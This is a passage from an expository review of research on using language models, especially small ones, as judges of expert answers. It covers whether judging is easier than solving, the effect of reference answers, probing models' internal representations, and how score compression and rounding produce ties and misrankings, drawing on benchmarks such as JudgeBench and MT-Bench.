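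## Can a model judge work it could not have done itself?

People often defend using small models as judges by saying that checking work is easier than producing it. Filling in a sudoku may take half an hour, for example, but anyone can check a finished grid in a minute by looking for repeated digits. If judging were always like this, a small model could mark the work of a much stronger one. The judge also sees the candidate's steps, so it only needs to follow a derivation, not find one.

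A completed sudoku is easy to check because the same quick test catches every wrong grid. Many expert questions have no such test, and nothing in the sentence "the pH is 8.4" shows whether the value is right. In *JEV-as-a-Judge*, Li, Miao and colleagues (2026) found this difference when they tested JEV, a judge that returns a probability for each verdict and writes no text. JEV came within three points of OpenAI's GPT-6 wherever the text itself showed the verdict. It fell behind in mathematics, code and logic, where a judge has to work out the verdict.

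### One false step

One question in MT-Bench, Zheng and colleagues' question set, asks for the area of a triangle with corners at (0, 0), (−1, 1) and (3, 3). The usual formula takes half the absolute value of this sum:

x₁(y₂ − y₃) + x₂(y₃ − y₁) + x₃(y₁ − y₂)

With these corners, the sum is 0 − 3 − 3 = −6, so the area is 3. *No Free Labels* (Krumdick, Lovering and colleagues, 2025) reproduces a GPT-4 answer that states the right formula and substitutes the right numbers but writes the middle term as +3. This makes the sum 0, and GPT-4 concludes that the three points lie on one line.

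The answer is sound except for one wrong sign, and even its conclusion follows from the faulty sum. A judge that looks for a suitable method and a clear explanation will find both. To catch the error, it has to multiply −1 by 3 again, or notice that (0, 0) and (3, 3) lie on the line y = x while (−1, 1) does not. Either way, it has to solve part of the problem itself. The multiplication is easy, but the judge doesn't know in advance which step is wrong, so it has to redo them all.

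GPT-4's answer was one of the reference answers supplied with MT-Bench to help judges grade other models. Krumdick and colleagues found that 15 of the 40 reference answers for mathematics and reasoning were wrong or inconsistent.

Careful recalculation doesn't always expose a wrong answer. *Judging What We Cannot Solve* (Son, Yang and colleagues, 2026) describes a research-level algebra problem whose answer is the number of "left cells" in a mathematical group, 11,504. One model-written solution correctly reduces the problem to counting these cells, but then assumes that there are as many cells as irreducible representations, a different feature of the group, and answers 170. Rejecting this solution requires knowing that the two numbers differ.

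Son and colleagues collected 70 such problems from mathematicians, each with four correct and five incorrect model-written solutions, and asked off-the-shelf judges to score the solutions from 1 to 10 without a reference. GPT-OSS-20B, an open OpenAI model somewhat above the size limit for a small judge, ranked a correct solution above an incorrect one about 69% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing. The 120-billion-parameter version, six times larger, did only slightly better on these problems, at 71%.

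### Pairs that look alike

*JudgeBench* assumes, contrary to the sudoku argument, that a model that cannot answer a question reliably will also struggle to tell its own right answers from its wrong ones. Its developers had GPT-4o answer each question several times and used a program to compare the results with the known solution. They kept only questions that GPT-4o had answered both correctly and incorrectly, and paired a right answer with a wrong one. Because the same model wrote both, the answers have similar styles, and a judge gains nothing by favouring a particular model's writing. GPT-4o-mini then checked the answers again, and the developers dropped those on which it disagreed with the program. Some of these were correct answers in the wrong format, which would have given the judge an unintended clue.

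The resulting 350 pairs cover college-level knowledge in subjects such as law and physics (154 pairs), reasoning (98), mathematics (56) and programming (42). Each judge sees every pair in both orders and gets no credit if its two verdicts conflict or are both ties. A judge that chose by coin toss each time would therefore score 25%, not 50%.

*JudgeBench* compared models using a prompt that tells the judge to write its own answer first. The prompt comes from *From Crowdsourced Data to High-Quality Benchmarks* (2024). Llama 3.1 8B scored 41%, GPT-4o-mini 50% and GPT-4o 57%. OpenAI's reasoning model o3-mini reached 81% at its highest reasoning setting. Newer models do far better. Qwen 3.6-27B, which is about twice the size limit for a small judge, scores at least 87% in *JudgeProfile* (2026).

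The developers of *JudgeBench* also tested the sudoku argument directly, by asking four large models to solve the same questions that they had judged.

| Model | Solving, all questions | Judging, all questions | Solving, maths | Judging, maths | Solving, coding | Judging, coding |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 54.6% | 56.6% | 58.9% | 75.0% | 73.8% | 59.5% |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 64.6% | 64.3% | 60.7% | 66.1% | 88.1% | 64.3% |
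| Llama 3.1 405B | 57.7% | 56.9% | 63.3% | 69.6% | 66.7% | 50.0% |
| Gemini 1.5 Pro | 40.3% | 47.1% | 37.5% | 64.3% | 64.3% | 26.2% |

Overall, three of the four models were about as good at judging solutions as at solving the problems themselves. Judging was easier than solving in mathematics but clearly harder in programming, perhaps because a judge that can't run a program has to predict how it would behave on every possible input. The comparison is rough, since guessing raises scores more in judging than in solving.

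A second experiment gives better support for a link between solving and judging. The developers built another set of pairs from Claude 3.5 Sonnet's answers. Claude's accuracy as a judge dropped from 64% on the pairs built from GPT-4o's answers to 45% on the new ones, while GPT-4o's dropped from 57% to 54%. The new pairs were somewhat harder for GPT-4o and much harder for Claude, whose own mistakes they contained.

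### Preference and correctness

A judge can be good at predicting which answer people prefer without being able to tell which one is correct. Norman and colleagues measured both abilities in the same 21 judges, from nine providers, in March and April 2026. They used 2,391 comparisons with human preferences from MT-Bench, the 350 pairs from *JudgeBench*, and 2,981 pairs of a good and a rejected answer from RewardBench, a test set for models that score answers. Every judge gave one verdict per pair to measure agreement. In further runs, most judges repeated their verdicts three to five times, and all saw MT-Bench pairs in both orders. The study included 118 runs and about 541,000 judgements.

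The table gives Cohen's kappa between each judge and the labels.

| Judge | MT-Bench | *JudgeBench* | RewardBench |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3 8B | 0.406 | 0.289 | 0.616 |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 0.465 | 0.283 | 0.769 |
| GPT-5.4-mini | 0.376 | 0.372 | 0.798 |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 0.435 | 0.653 | 0.873 |
| GPT-oss 120B | 0.441 | 0.687 | 0.880 |
| GPT-5.4 | 0.457 | 0.606 | 0.879 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 0.511 | 0.841 | 0.898 |
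| Claude Opus 4.6 | 0.489 | 0.875 | 0.879 |

On MT-Bench, Qwen3 8B scores only 0.08 below Claude Opus 4.6, and all 21 judges score between 0.38 and 0.51. On *JudgeBench*, Qwen3 8B trails Opus by 0.59. It picked the correct answer in 64.5% of those pairs, compared with 95.6% for Opus and 50% for random guessing.

The labels explain part of this contrast. People disagree about which answer they prefer, so no judge can match all of them, and even the best stays near 0.5 on MT-Bench. That ceiling makes differences between judges harder to see, but it can't explain why Qwen3 8B does so badly on *JudgeBench*. RewardBench has no such ceiling either, since the best judges reach about 0.9 there, and Qwen3 8B still scores 0.62. The difficulty of the pairs is a more likely reason for its low score on *JudgeBench*.

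Model size explains the *JudgeBench* results poorly. Llama 3.3 70B has almost nine times as many parameters as Qwen3 8B but scores no higher. Llama ranks fifth of 21 on MT-Bench and twentieth on *JudgeBench*, so a developer who chose it for its agreement with human preferences would get one of the worst judges of correctness. Claude Haiku 4.5, from Anthropic's cheapest tier, ranks fifteenth on MT-Bench but beats the full-size GPT-5.4 on *JudgeBench*.

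The judges' ability to solve the problems probably explains more. OpenAI's successive models GPT-4o, GPT-4.1 and GPT-5.4 have kappas of 0.31, 0.49 and 0.61 on *JudgeBench*, while their kappas on MT-Bench stay close to 0.45. Over the same period, models became much better at mathematics and programming. But Norman and colleagues didn't have the judges solve the questions, so their data can't confirm this explanation.

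Most of the judges that have built-in reasoning, including Qwen3 8B and GPT-5.4, also ran with it switched off or limited. With o3-mini, *JudgeBench* accuracy rose from 71% at the lowest reasoning setting to 81% at the highest, so Qwen3 8B might well do better with its reasoning on. Its 0.29 measures how well it judges when run quickly and cheaply, which is how many people would use it.

### Giving the judge the answer

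If small judges fail because they can't work out the answer, a reference answer should help them most on questions they can't solve. Krumdick and colleagues tested this by keeping the judge and the answers the same and changing only the reference. They used 40 mathematics and reasoning questions from MT-Bench, with corrected references, and 160 new business and finance questions, which they wrote with specialists at about an hour per question. Six models answered all 200. Three annotators with finance-related degrees marked each answer, counting it as wrong if any part was wrong.

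Five of the six models also served as judges. They wrote out their reasoning before each verdict, and the majority verdict from five runs counted. In the pointwise test, they marked 1,036 answers right or wrong. In the pairwise test, they chose between a right and a wrong answer 604 times, seeing each pair in both orders. They did this with no reference, with one they had written themselves, and with one written by a human. The table gives their agreement with the annotators as Cohen's kappa.

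| Judge | Pointwise: none | Own | Human | Pairwise: none | Own | Human |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen 2.5 7B | 0.25 | 0.43 | 0.63 | 0.17 | 0.24 | 0.56 |
| Phi-4 (14 billion) | 0.27 | 0.47 | 0.72 | 0.45 | 0.55 | 0.77 |
| Yi 1.5 34B | 0.38 | 0.37 | 0.63 | 0.17 | 0.19 | 0.50 |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 0.42 | 0.53 | 0.78 | 0.39 | 0.52 | 0.87 |
| GPT-4o | 0.48 | 0.52 | 0.68 | 0.47 | 0.64 | 0.85 |

In pointwise judging, the human reference narrows the gap between Qwen 2.5 7B and GPT-4o from 0.23 to 0.05 and puts Phi-4 slightly ahead of GPT-4o. In pairwise judging, the reference improves both Qwen and GPT-4o by almost 0.4, so the gap hardly changes, from 0.30 to 0.29. Qwen may still be much worse at comparing two responses partly because a judge gets no credit for a pair if its verdict changes with the order of the responses.

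Krumdick and colleagues conclude that a weak judge with a good reference beats a strong judge with a reference it wrote itself. Their results support this in pointwise judging, where Qwen with a human reference scores 0.63 and GPT-4o with its own reference scores 0.52. In pairwise judging, GPT-4o scores higher, at 0.64 to Qwen's 0.56.

They also separated the questions each judge had answered correctly from those it had got wrong. In pointwise judging without a reference, Phi-4 has a kappa of 0.48 on the questions it answered correctly and 0.07 on the rest. GPT-4o has 0.46 and 0.21, so a large judge has the same weakness. On the questions each judge got wrong, a human reference raises Phi-4 from 0.07 to 0.57 and GPT-4o from 0.21 to 0.67. Most of the difficulty therefore came from not having a correct answer, though these questions are probably harder to mark for other reasons too.

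A reference that the judge writes itself helps only if it is correct. In pairwise judging, GPT-4o's own references raise its kappa from 0.51 to 0.78 on the questions it can answer but lower it from 0.28 to 0.14 on the others. Without a reference, Qwen compares answers about as badly on questions it can solve (0.12) as on those it can't (0.16). With its own solution in the prompt, its kappa on the questions it can solve rises to 0.45, so it evidently wasn't using its ability to solve them when it judged without a reference.

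Judges given a reference answer do more than match text. As a baseline, Krumdick and colleagues picked whichever answer was more similar to the human reference. The best of several similarity measures reached a kappa of 0.38, while the weakest judge given the same references reached 0.50.

A wrong reference is worse than no reference. On questions that GPT-4o can answer, kappa was 0.69 with human references, 0.46 with none and 0.21 with references that people had edited to contain a mistake. Kappa was 0.61 with GPT-4o's own references after a person had confirmed they were correct. Experts could therefore check model-written references instead of writing their own, though they would still have to check every one.

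Research problems may not have reference answers yet, so Son and colleagues used known answers to related problems instead. They showed a model one candidate solution and asked it to solve easier variants of the problem, on the theory that only a correct method would carry over. With GPT-OSS-20B, this approach ranked correct solutions above incorrect ones 79% of the time, ten percentage points more than asking the same model for a score. But mathematicians had to write and solve the variants, and were paid about $600 for each problem with its variants and solutions.

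Developers also try to use fewer expert labels by correcting a judge statistically. Experts mark a small sample, and developers use the judge's errors on that sample to adjust its marks on everything else. *Limits to scalable evaluation at the frontier* proves that when the judge is no more accurate than the model it evaluates, no correction method can reduce the number of expert labels needed by more than half.

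### Standards that nobody has written down

A reference can only help if someone can write down what makes an answer good, which is often hard in law. *LLM-as-a-Judge is Bad, Based on AI Attempting the Exam* (2025) tested three language models on the entrance exam for Poland's National Appeal Chamber. They scored 70 to 74 points on the knowledge test, where the examiners expected more than 90%. Marks from another language model differed substantially from those of the examiners, who were experienced members of the chamber and judges. The grading model may have lacked enough legal knowledge, or the examiners may have applied standards that weren't in their marking instructions.

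Spangher, Huang and colleagues (2026), in *Verifiable, Articulable, and Tacit Components of Preference*, tried to measure how much of people's judgement fits into written criteria. They collected 2.8 million texts with real verdicts, such as whether a journal or conference accepted a paper, whether a programmer's change went into the software, or how many readers voted for a story. They then compared three ways of predicting the verdicts on 42 tasks across seven fields. The first used only features that a program can check. The second added criteria that a language model judged from a written description. The third learned directly from the texts and their verdicts.

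To predict whether a paper will be cited often, an evaluator could use a program to test whether the paper's experiments give the same result when rerun, and a written criterion to check whether it compares its method with suitable alternatives. Elegant presentation is harder to test with a program or define in a written criterion, but a model might still learn to recognise it from many examples.

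Written criteria and programs captured at least 85% of the predictable preference in coding, mathematics, journalism and law, but only 61% to 85% in creative writing and peer review. Even in mathematics, 8% to 26% was not captured, depending on the task. The uncaptured share tended to be larger when the work was novel or surprising, and when more people judged it.

To make the written criteria as good as possible, Spangher and colleagues used four methods to discover them and refined the wording of each one. They also estimated how much any undiscovered criteria could add, and tried judges of different sizes and families to rule out a weak judge as the cause of the gap. The model that learned from the texts was only Llama 3.1 8B with further training, so a small model can pick up some standards from examples that even a larger judge misses when it has only a written list.

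This doesn't prove that experts have knowledge they can't express. Spangher and colleagues say only that they ruled out several other explanations. Votes, citations and book deals also depend on fashion and reputation, so matching them isn't the same as matching a specialist's opinion of quality. Still, a judge could apply every item on a specialist's list correctly and give a score the specialist would reject, because the list is incomplete.

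### What small models compute but do not write

The results so far come from judges' written output. Li, Zhang and colleagues (2026) argue in *Rethinking LLM-as-a-Judge* that small models encode more information about an answer's quality than their verdicts show. They propose that evaluating an answer takes much less capacity than writing one, and that small models fail mainly at putting their evaluation into words. They call their alternative "Representation-as-a-Judge".

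Their method uses the numbers a model computes internally as it processes a prompt. Llama 3 8B answered questions from three test sets: school arithmetic, competition mathematics (MATH) and graduate-level science (GPQA). DeepSeek-V3, a much larger model, scored each answer from 1 to 5 on five qualities, including logic and factual accuracy. The researchers then gave each small model the same evaluation prompt and trained a simple classifier, called a probe, to predict DeepSeek-V3's scores from the small model's internal numbers, leaving the small model itself unchanged.

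The table compares the probes with the same models' written verdicts on whether an answer was high quality (4 or 5) or low quality (1 to 3). Scores are F1 averages weighted by how common each label is. Calling every answer low quality would score about 45.

| Model | Logic, MATH: prompted | Logic, MATH: probe | Facts, GPQA: prompted | Facts, GPQA: probe |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-0.6B | 52.0 | 78.8 | 56.0 | 76.4 |
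| Llama 3.2 1B | 45.5 | 78.8 | 71.2 | 80.5 |
| Qwen3-1.7B | 51.3 | 83.7 | 49.9 | 87.1 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 64.8 | 79.8 | 58.1 | 74.2 |

The probes do much better than prompting, even in models of about a billion parameters, which were nearly useless as prompted judges in most other tests. Predicting the exact score is harder, and there the probes mostly reach 40 to 65, while the prompted models usually stay below 30.

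These results are encouraging, but they don't show that a small model can recognise a wrong answer to a problem it can't solve. The probes learned to match DeepSeek-V3 rather than human experts, so its mistakes count as correct. The tests were also small, with between 17 and 142 answers in each test set after the researchers balanced the five scores.

The probes also transfer badly. Li and colleagues trained probes for Qwen3-1.7B on school arithmetic and tested them on competition mathematics, and vice versa. The ten scores for telling high from low quality range from 24 to 63, and six are no better than calling every answer low quality would achieve. The same model's probes scored between 72 and 93 when trained and tested on the same set, though Li and colleagues describe the two sets of results as comparable.

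The probes may be detecting hard questions instead of wrong answers. Llama 3 8B gets hard questions wrong more often than easy ones, so a probe could predict many of DeepSeek's scores from the question alone. Each question came with only one answer, so the results can't rule this out. *JudgeBench* would be a better test because both answers in a pair belong to the same question, but Li and colleagues did not try their probes on it.

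## Why is a good answer hard to tell from an excellent one?

A judge with good knowledge of its subject can still rank two good answers badly. The difference in quality between them may be smaller than the inconsistency in the judge's scores, or too small to change a whole-number score. The error equation from the first section gives the size of both effects.

### The odds of ranking two answers correctly

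Suppose experts would score one answer higher than another, and call the difference between their scores the gap. Leaving out length and other irrelevant features, subtract the judge's score for the weaker answer from its score for the better one. The offset cancels, which leaves:

difference in the judge's scores = slope × gap + (noise on the better answer − noise on the weaker one)

The judge ranks the two correctly when this difference is above zero. If the noise on each answer follows its own normal distribution, the familiar bell curve, then so does the difference between the two noise terms. Its standard deviation is √2 times as large, because the variances of independent errors add up. This gives the chance of a correct ranking:

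**chance = Φ(slope × gap / (noise × √2))**

In this formula, "noise" is the standard deviation of the noise on one score. Φ(x) is the share of a standard bell curve, with mean 0 and standard deviation 1, that lies below x. So Φ(0) is 50%, Φ(1) is 84% and Φ(2) is 98%. With the noise set to one point, the formula gives these results:

| Gap between the answers | Slope 1 | Slope 0.4 |
|---|---|---|
| 3 points | 98% | 80% |
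| 1 point | 76% | 61% |
| 0.5 points | 64% | 56% |

On close pairs, even the uncompressed judge is wrong more than a third of the time, and the compressed judge does little better than chance.

How well a judge ranks answers depends on the ratio of its slope to its noise, so halving the slope does the same harm as doubling the noise. A judge with compressed scores can still rank answers just as well if its noise shrinks as much as its slope. It could score three answers 7.0, 7.1 and 7.2 and get the order right every time. But most prompts ask for a whole number, which can't express those differences.

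### How rounding produces ties

If experts would score two answers 8 and 8.5, a judge with a slope of 0.4 places them only 0.2 points apart, for example at 7.7 and 7.9, and rounds both to 8. Two scores 0.2 apart fall on different sides of a rounding boundary only one time in five, so without any noise this judge would give the two answers the same score 80% of the time. Answers three points apart would never tie, because the judge would place them 1.2 points apart, and scores more than one point apart always have a rounding boundary between them.

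Noise breaks many of these ties, but mostly at random. With one point of noise, the judge scores the better answer higher in 42% of cases and the weaker one higher in 31%. The other 27% are ties. If a coin toss settles the ties, the judge is right about 55% of the time.

A shorter scale makes ties more common. Half a point on a scale from 1 to 10 corresponds to about 0.22 points on a scale from 1 to 5, and the noise-free judge with a slope of 0.4 would give two answers that far apart the same score about nine times in ten.

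### Twelve judges scoring one answer at a time

Girrbach, Su and colleagues (2025) measured these effects in real judges in *Reference-Free Rating of LLM Responses via Latent Information*. They drew 5,000 prompts, each with a preferred and a rejected response, from a public collection of 273,000. Twelve judges scored every response on its own, without a reference, on scales of 1 to 5 and 1 to 10. The judges had between 7 and 70 billion parameters, and three had extra training as judges. Each judge scored each response ten times with random sampling.

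Girrbach and colleagues first checked how often a judge's score for a response matched the score it gave that response most often. The two most consistent judges, both with 70 billion parameters, gave their most frequent score 70% to 80% of the time. Llama3 8B and Prometheus-v2 7B, a model trained for judging, did so only 40% to 50% of the time.

The scores also bunched near the top. Preferred responses often averaged above 8 out of 10, and rejected ones scored only slightly lower. Two of the 70-billion-parameter judges, Qwen2.5 and Selene-1, gave even the rejected responses an average between 7 and 8. When the averages are this close, a one-point error can erase or reverse the difference.

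To see how this affects rankings, Girrbach and colleagues compared the scores with the collection's preferences, which came from GPT-4. Strict agreement is the share of pairs in which the judge scored the preferred response higher. Lenient agreement also counts ties as correct, so the difference between the two is the share of ties.

| Judge | Scale | Strict | Lenient | Ties | Wrong order |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
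| Llama3 8B | 1–5 | 32.5% | 75.3% | 42.8% | 24.7% |
| Phi-4 (14 billion) | 1–5 | 29.4% | 91.6% | 62.2% | 8.4% |
| Llama3 70B | 1–5 | 50.1% | 92.6% | 42.5% | 7.4% |
| Llama3 8B | 1–10 | 42.6% | 65.5% | 22.9% | 34.5% |
| Phi-4 (14 billion) | 1–10 | 42.7% | 82.4% | 39.7% | 17.6% |
| Llama3 70B | 1–10 | 61.2% | 88.3% | 27.1% | 11.7% |

Llama3 8B looks slightly better than Phi-4 on the shorter scale by strict agreement alone, but the two judges fail in different ways. Phi-4 gives both responses the same score in most pairs, but when it does separate them, it ranks them correctly 78% of the time. Llama3 8B separates more pairs but ranks only 57% of those correctly, which is not much better than chance.

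When Llama3 8B moved from a five-point scale to a ten-point one, its ties fell by 20 percentage points, but it ranked only about half of the newly separated pairs correctly. Phi-4 ranked about 59% of its newly separated pairs correctly, and Llama3 70B about 72%. A finer scale thus helps a judge that can detect differences too small to report on a coarser one, but it only replaces Llama3 8B's ties with guesses.

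These figures are an imperfect measure of expert-level judging. GPT-4 is not an expert panel, so a judge might disagree with it and be right. The collection also always marks one response as preferred, even when the two are equally good and a tie would be the best verdict.

Girrbach and colleagues also tried pointwise scores from 1 to 10 on existing test sets, breaking ties at random, so guessing would rank 50% of pairs correctly. Phi-4 ranked 83% correctly in RewardBench but only 59% in JudgeBench, and Llama 3.3 70B ranked 84% and 60%. In JudgeBench, the same model wrote both answers in a pair, and the wrong one looks much like the right one. The drop fits the formula, but JudgeBench also requires more knowledge, and these results can't separate the two effects.

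### Measuring compression in essay scores

A judge's bunched scores are compressed only if people see larger differences in the same work. To check this, researchers can regress the judge's scores on the human scores and look at the slope, as *What a difference two years make* (2026) does for AI scoring of a physics exam.

Rao and Callison-Burch (2026), in *Decision Models vs. LLMs as Rubric Judges*, fitted such slopes to 258 essays by American school students learning English. Two trained raters had marked each essay from 1 to 5 on six traits, such as grammar and vocabulary, giving each judge 1,548 marks to reproduce. The judges were JEV, the model that returns probabilities instead of text, and three models marketed as fast and low-priced: GPT-5.6 Luna, Gemini 3.8 Flash and DeepSeek V4.1 Flash. The slopes ran from 0.29 for one way of using JEV to 0.44 for Gemini, so when the raters' mark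 rose by one level, even Gemini's rose by less than half a level on average.

Part of this shortfall comes from the raters. When human scores contain random error, some essays get a high mark partly by luck, and a judge that scores only their real quality will mark them lower. This flattens the slope even if the judge doesn't compress its scores. A regression of one rater's marks on the other's gave a slope of 0.50, so at first sight Gemini looks almost as good as a person.

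Rao and Callison-Burch warn that this comparison makes the judges look better than they are. The judges were compared with the average of two ratings, which contains less random error than the single rating used to compare the raters with each other. A standard formula gives a rough correction. If the two raters' errors are independent and equally large, a slope of 0.50 between them means that error accounts for half the variation in a single rating and a third of the variation in the average. A judge with no compression would then have a slope of about 0.67 against the average. Dividing the judges' slopes, which ranged from 0.29 to 0.44, by 0.67 suggests that their scores reflected only about 43% to 66% of the real differences, even after allowing for human error.

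This affects the best essays most. Gemini's marks were 0.59 levels below the raters' for the weakest group of essays and 1.09 levels below for the strongest. When the raters' averages are rounded to whole levels, 36% of them are at level 4 or 5, while no judge gave more than about 4% of its marks at those levels. Raising all of a judge's marks by one level would correct much of its severity, which the next section discusses, but it wouldn't change the slope, except where marks reach the top of the scale.

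### Do larger models compress less?

Using a larger model doesn't eliminate score compression. In *Close in Order, Off in Scale*, Rangel and Davalos (2026) gave 18 open models, with between 21 billion and 1.6 trillion parameters, 1,000 argumentative school essays that human raters had scored from 1 to 6. All 18 models compressed their scores toward the middle, with 97% at 2, 3 or 4, compared with 85% of the human scores. The models' average score was 2.15 for essays that people scored 1 and 4.00 for essays that people scored 6, so a five-point difference shrank to 1.85 points, a slope of about 0.37 before any allowance for human error. The typical model matched the human score on only 3% of the 72 essays that people had scored 5 or 6.

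An average score can hide a model's errors at both ends of the scale. Kimi-K2.6, a model with about a trillion parameters, overrated weak essays about as much as it underrated strong ones, so its average score was only 0.01 points below that of the human raters.

The smallest model in the study, GPT-OSS-20B, agreed least with the human scores, so size had some influence at the low end. Across all 18 models, though, size was only weakly related to agreement, and the relation could have arisen by chance. Gemma-4-31B was statistically indistinguishable in agreement from the best model, which is 24 times its size. All 18 models exceed the size limit for a small judge, but the results give little reason to think that a lack of parameters causes compression.

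Frontier models also compress scores toward the middle of the scale. In *Auditing Multimodal LLM Raters*, Zhang, Elluri and colleagues (2026) had versions of GPT-5, Gemini and Claude score 597 clock drawings from a screening test for dementia. The scale runs from 0 (not recognisable as a clock) to 5 (accurate), and clinical use depends mostly on the two ends. The models tended to give a 1 to drawings that deserved a 0, and a 4 to drawings that deserved a 5. GPT-5 was still within one point of the human score on 92% of the drawings, so a judge that compresses scores can look accurate by this measure.

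### A ceiling in research mathematics

Son and colleagues plotted the scores from 1 to 10 that four judges gave to correct and incorrect solutions in the research-level mathematics test described in the previous section. GPT-OSS-20B and the 120-billion-parameter version of the same model used most of the scale. Two Qwen3 models, with 30 and 235 billion parameters, gave most solutions scores close to 10. This tendency was stronger in the 235-billion-parameter model, the largest of the four judges.

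The ceiling harmed the rankings less than one might expect. Qwen3-235B ranked a correct solution above an incorrect one 69.5% of the time, slightly more often than GPT-OSS-20B (69.0%). This is possible because Son and colleagues averaged 64 scores for each solution. If one solution receives a 10 in 60 runs and another does in 50, their averages differ, even though a single run would usually give both a 10. Someone who asks for one score per answer, as most users of a cheap judge do, would see far more ties.

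The ceiling may matter more for picking the single best solution. GPT-OSS-20B's top-ranked solution was correct for 72% of the problems, compared with 63% for Qwen3-235B's. With only 70 problems, chance could explain that difference. Son and colleagues suspect that Qwen's overconfident scores make it worse at distinguishing finely between the leading solutions.

### What causes compression?

Girrbach and colleagues suggest that a judge with no reference defaults to a generous score because most responses look strong in isolation, but they didn't test this. The idea is plausible, since a fluent answer about acid titration doesn't show what a better one would contain, whereas a second answer beside it might. Testing it would require having the same judges score the same responses both alone and side by side.

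Zhang and colleagues gave GPT-5 thirty scored clock drawings, five for each level of the scale, to compare with each new drawing. Its scores were still compressed, and they were also compressed when the clinical terms were removed from the prompt. Having examples for comparison was therefore not enough to prevent compression, at least for a large model scoring images. A small model comparing two texts might behave differently.

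Prompts that ask for a wider spread of marks don't stop models from compressing them into a narrow range. *Machine–human agreement in marking undergraduate assignments* (2026) reports this compression in every model from three providers, even with prompts designed to counteract it.

Coarse scales are a second possible cause, though the evidence is mixed. Rangel and Davalos found that whole-number scores lose information that nobody can recover afterwards. They used 100 human-scored essays to learn where each human level begins on the best model's scale, then applied these cut-points to the remaining essays. Agreement with human scores fell from 0.575 to 0.538 on a weighted kappa, which penalises large errors more. If a judge has given a 4 to essays that deserve a 4 and others that deserve a 6, moving the cut-points can't separate them. The same procedure reached 0.621 when applied to the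 average score of three models, which can fall between whole numbers.

Giving the judge a wider scale doesn't reliably help, however. Li, Zhao and colleagues (2026), in *Grading Scale Impact on LLM-as-a-Judge*, asked twelve graduate students and six models, including the small Mistral 7B, to score the same 150 items from 0 to 5, from 0 to 10 and from 0 to 100. The models' average scores were closest to the students' on the 0-to-5 scale and furthest from them on the 0-to-10 scale. Fractions were allowed on all three scales, so the experiment tested the range of the numbers, not the effect of rounding. It also measured closeness to the human scores across all items, which a judge can improve without getting better at comparing answers of similar quality.

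Son and colleagues' results suggest that a coarse scale does little harm when a judge scores each answer many times. They replaced the scale from 1 to 10 with a verdict of correct or incorrect and again averaged 64 runs. For GPT-OSS-20B, the resulting ranking had a correlation of 0.94 with the original. Rounding is thus mainly a problem for single scores. A later section covers ways to avoid it, such as using the probability that the model assigns to each possible score.

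A third possible cause is instruction tuning, which trains a model that merely continues text to follow requests. Sato, Kim and colleagues (2026) tested this directly in *Exploring the Effects of Alignment on Numerical Bias in Large Language Models*, using four small models with 7 or 8 billion parameters: Gemma, Mistral, Llama 3 and Qwen 2. Each model has a version from before instruction tuning and one from after it, and the later version has usually also been trained on human preferences. Both versions scored translations and grammar corrections from 0 to 9.

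The scores varied widely before the training, but afterwards they clustered around 8 in many of the tests, in similar patterns even where the human scores differed. Sato and colleagues measured the clustering by kurtosis, which is high when most scores are close to one value and a few lie far from it. For English-to-German translations, the kurtosis of the human scores was 1.5. Gemma's rose from 0.3 to 128 with training, and Llama's from 2.5 to 21.

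Taken together, the tests provide weaker evidence than these numbers alone. Kurtosis rose in all 12 comparisons on grammar correction but in only 15 of 28 on translation, where it rose for all seven language pairs with Gemma but only one with Qwen. Instruction tuning can therefore produce clustering, but how much depends on the model and the task.

The trained models were usually better judges than the untrained ones, correlating more closely with human scores in 24 of the 28 translation comparisons. All four exceptions involved Gemma. Sato and colleagues note that the untrained versions may have spread their scores widely because they followed the instructions poorly and answered partly at random. In the formula's terms, training usually seems to have reduced the noise by more than it reduced the slope.

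Some of the clustering may have little to do with quality, because language models tend to produce certain numbers even when they have nothing to score. *Mitigating Scoring Bias in LLM-as-a-Judge via Random Number Generation* (2026) measured this tendency by asking models for random numbers. The researchers then lowered the probability of the numbers each model favoured and raised that of the others when the model scored answers. With five models on four tasks, this worked better than existing correction methods. *Evaluating Scoring Bias in LLM-as-a-Judge* (2025) also reports that judges favour particular scores. The spread of scores from the small Qwen3-8B changed more than those of the other judges when the researchers reordered or relabelled the levels of the rubric.

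Judges compress scores even when they are harsh, so a generous default can't fully explain the problem. The judges in Rao and Callison-Burch's study scored learners' essays far lower than the human raters did and still had slopes well under one. Missing knowledge probably contributes too. Son and colleagues found that a judge's average scores for correct and incorrect solutions were much closer together on the problems it was least able to solve.

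### How well do experts agree on small differences?

Experts also struggle with close comparisons. The two trained raters in the essay study gave marks within one level of each other 98% of the time, but identical marks only about half the time. The rank correlation between them was 0.48. If their marks were normally distributed, they would put a random pair of essays in the same order about 67% of the time, and less often when the essays were close in quality. JEV's rank correlation with the raters' average was also 0.48, so by that measure it ordered the essays about as well as one trained rater. The comparison again favours JEV, though, because the average contains less error than one rater's marks.

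Experts agreed with each other much less in *PRBench* than in *ProfBench*, even on yes-or-no criteria. Rating an answer on a scale leaves more room for differences of taste, because each expert also has to decide how much a small flaw should count.

Noisy human labels also make a judge look less certain than it is. In *VLM Judges Can Rank but Cannot Score*, Kumar, Tayebati and colleagues (2026) tested three judges on answers to questions about images, including a trained judge with 7 billion parameters. The judges overrated poor answers and underrated good ones, and exactly matched the human score only about a third of the time. For each answer, Kumar and colleagues calculated a range that should contain the human score 90% of the time. These ranges were about three points wide on a scale from 1 to 5, which is almost useless. But only one person had scored each answer. On image captions whose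 scores combined several people's ratings, the 7-billion-parameter judge's ranges were 4.5 times narrower. Describing a picture is also a simpler and more uniform task, so better labels explain only part of the improvement.

The formula also shows how errors in expert scores can hide the difference between a good judge and a poor one. Suppose that each expert also has one point of noise, and that the true scores of the two answers are half a point apart. Each expert picks the better answer 64% of the time, and two experts agree with each other only 54% of the time. A perfect judge would therefore match a single expert on 64% of such pairs, and the judge with a slope of 0.4 would match on 52%. A test with a few dozen close pairs could easily miss that difference. If nine experts scored every answer and the test used their average, the perfect judge would match it 86% of the time and the judge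 with a slope of 0.4 would match it 54% of the time.

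## Are small judges too lenient?

Small judges tend to be too lenient when they mark answers right or wrong, but many judges, small and large, are too harsh when they apply specialists' criteria or grade essays.

### Judges that miss wrong answers

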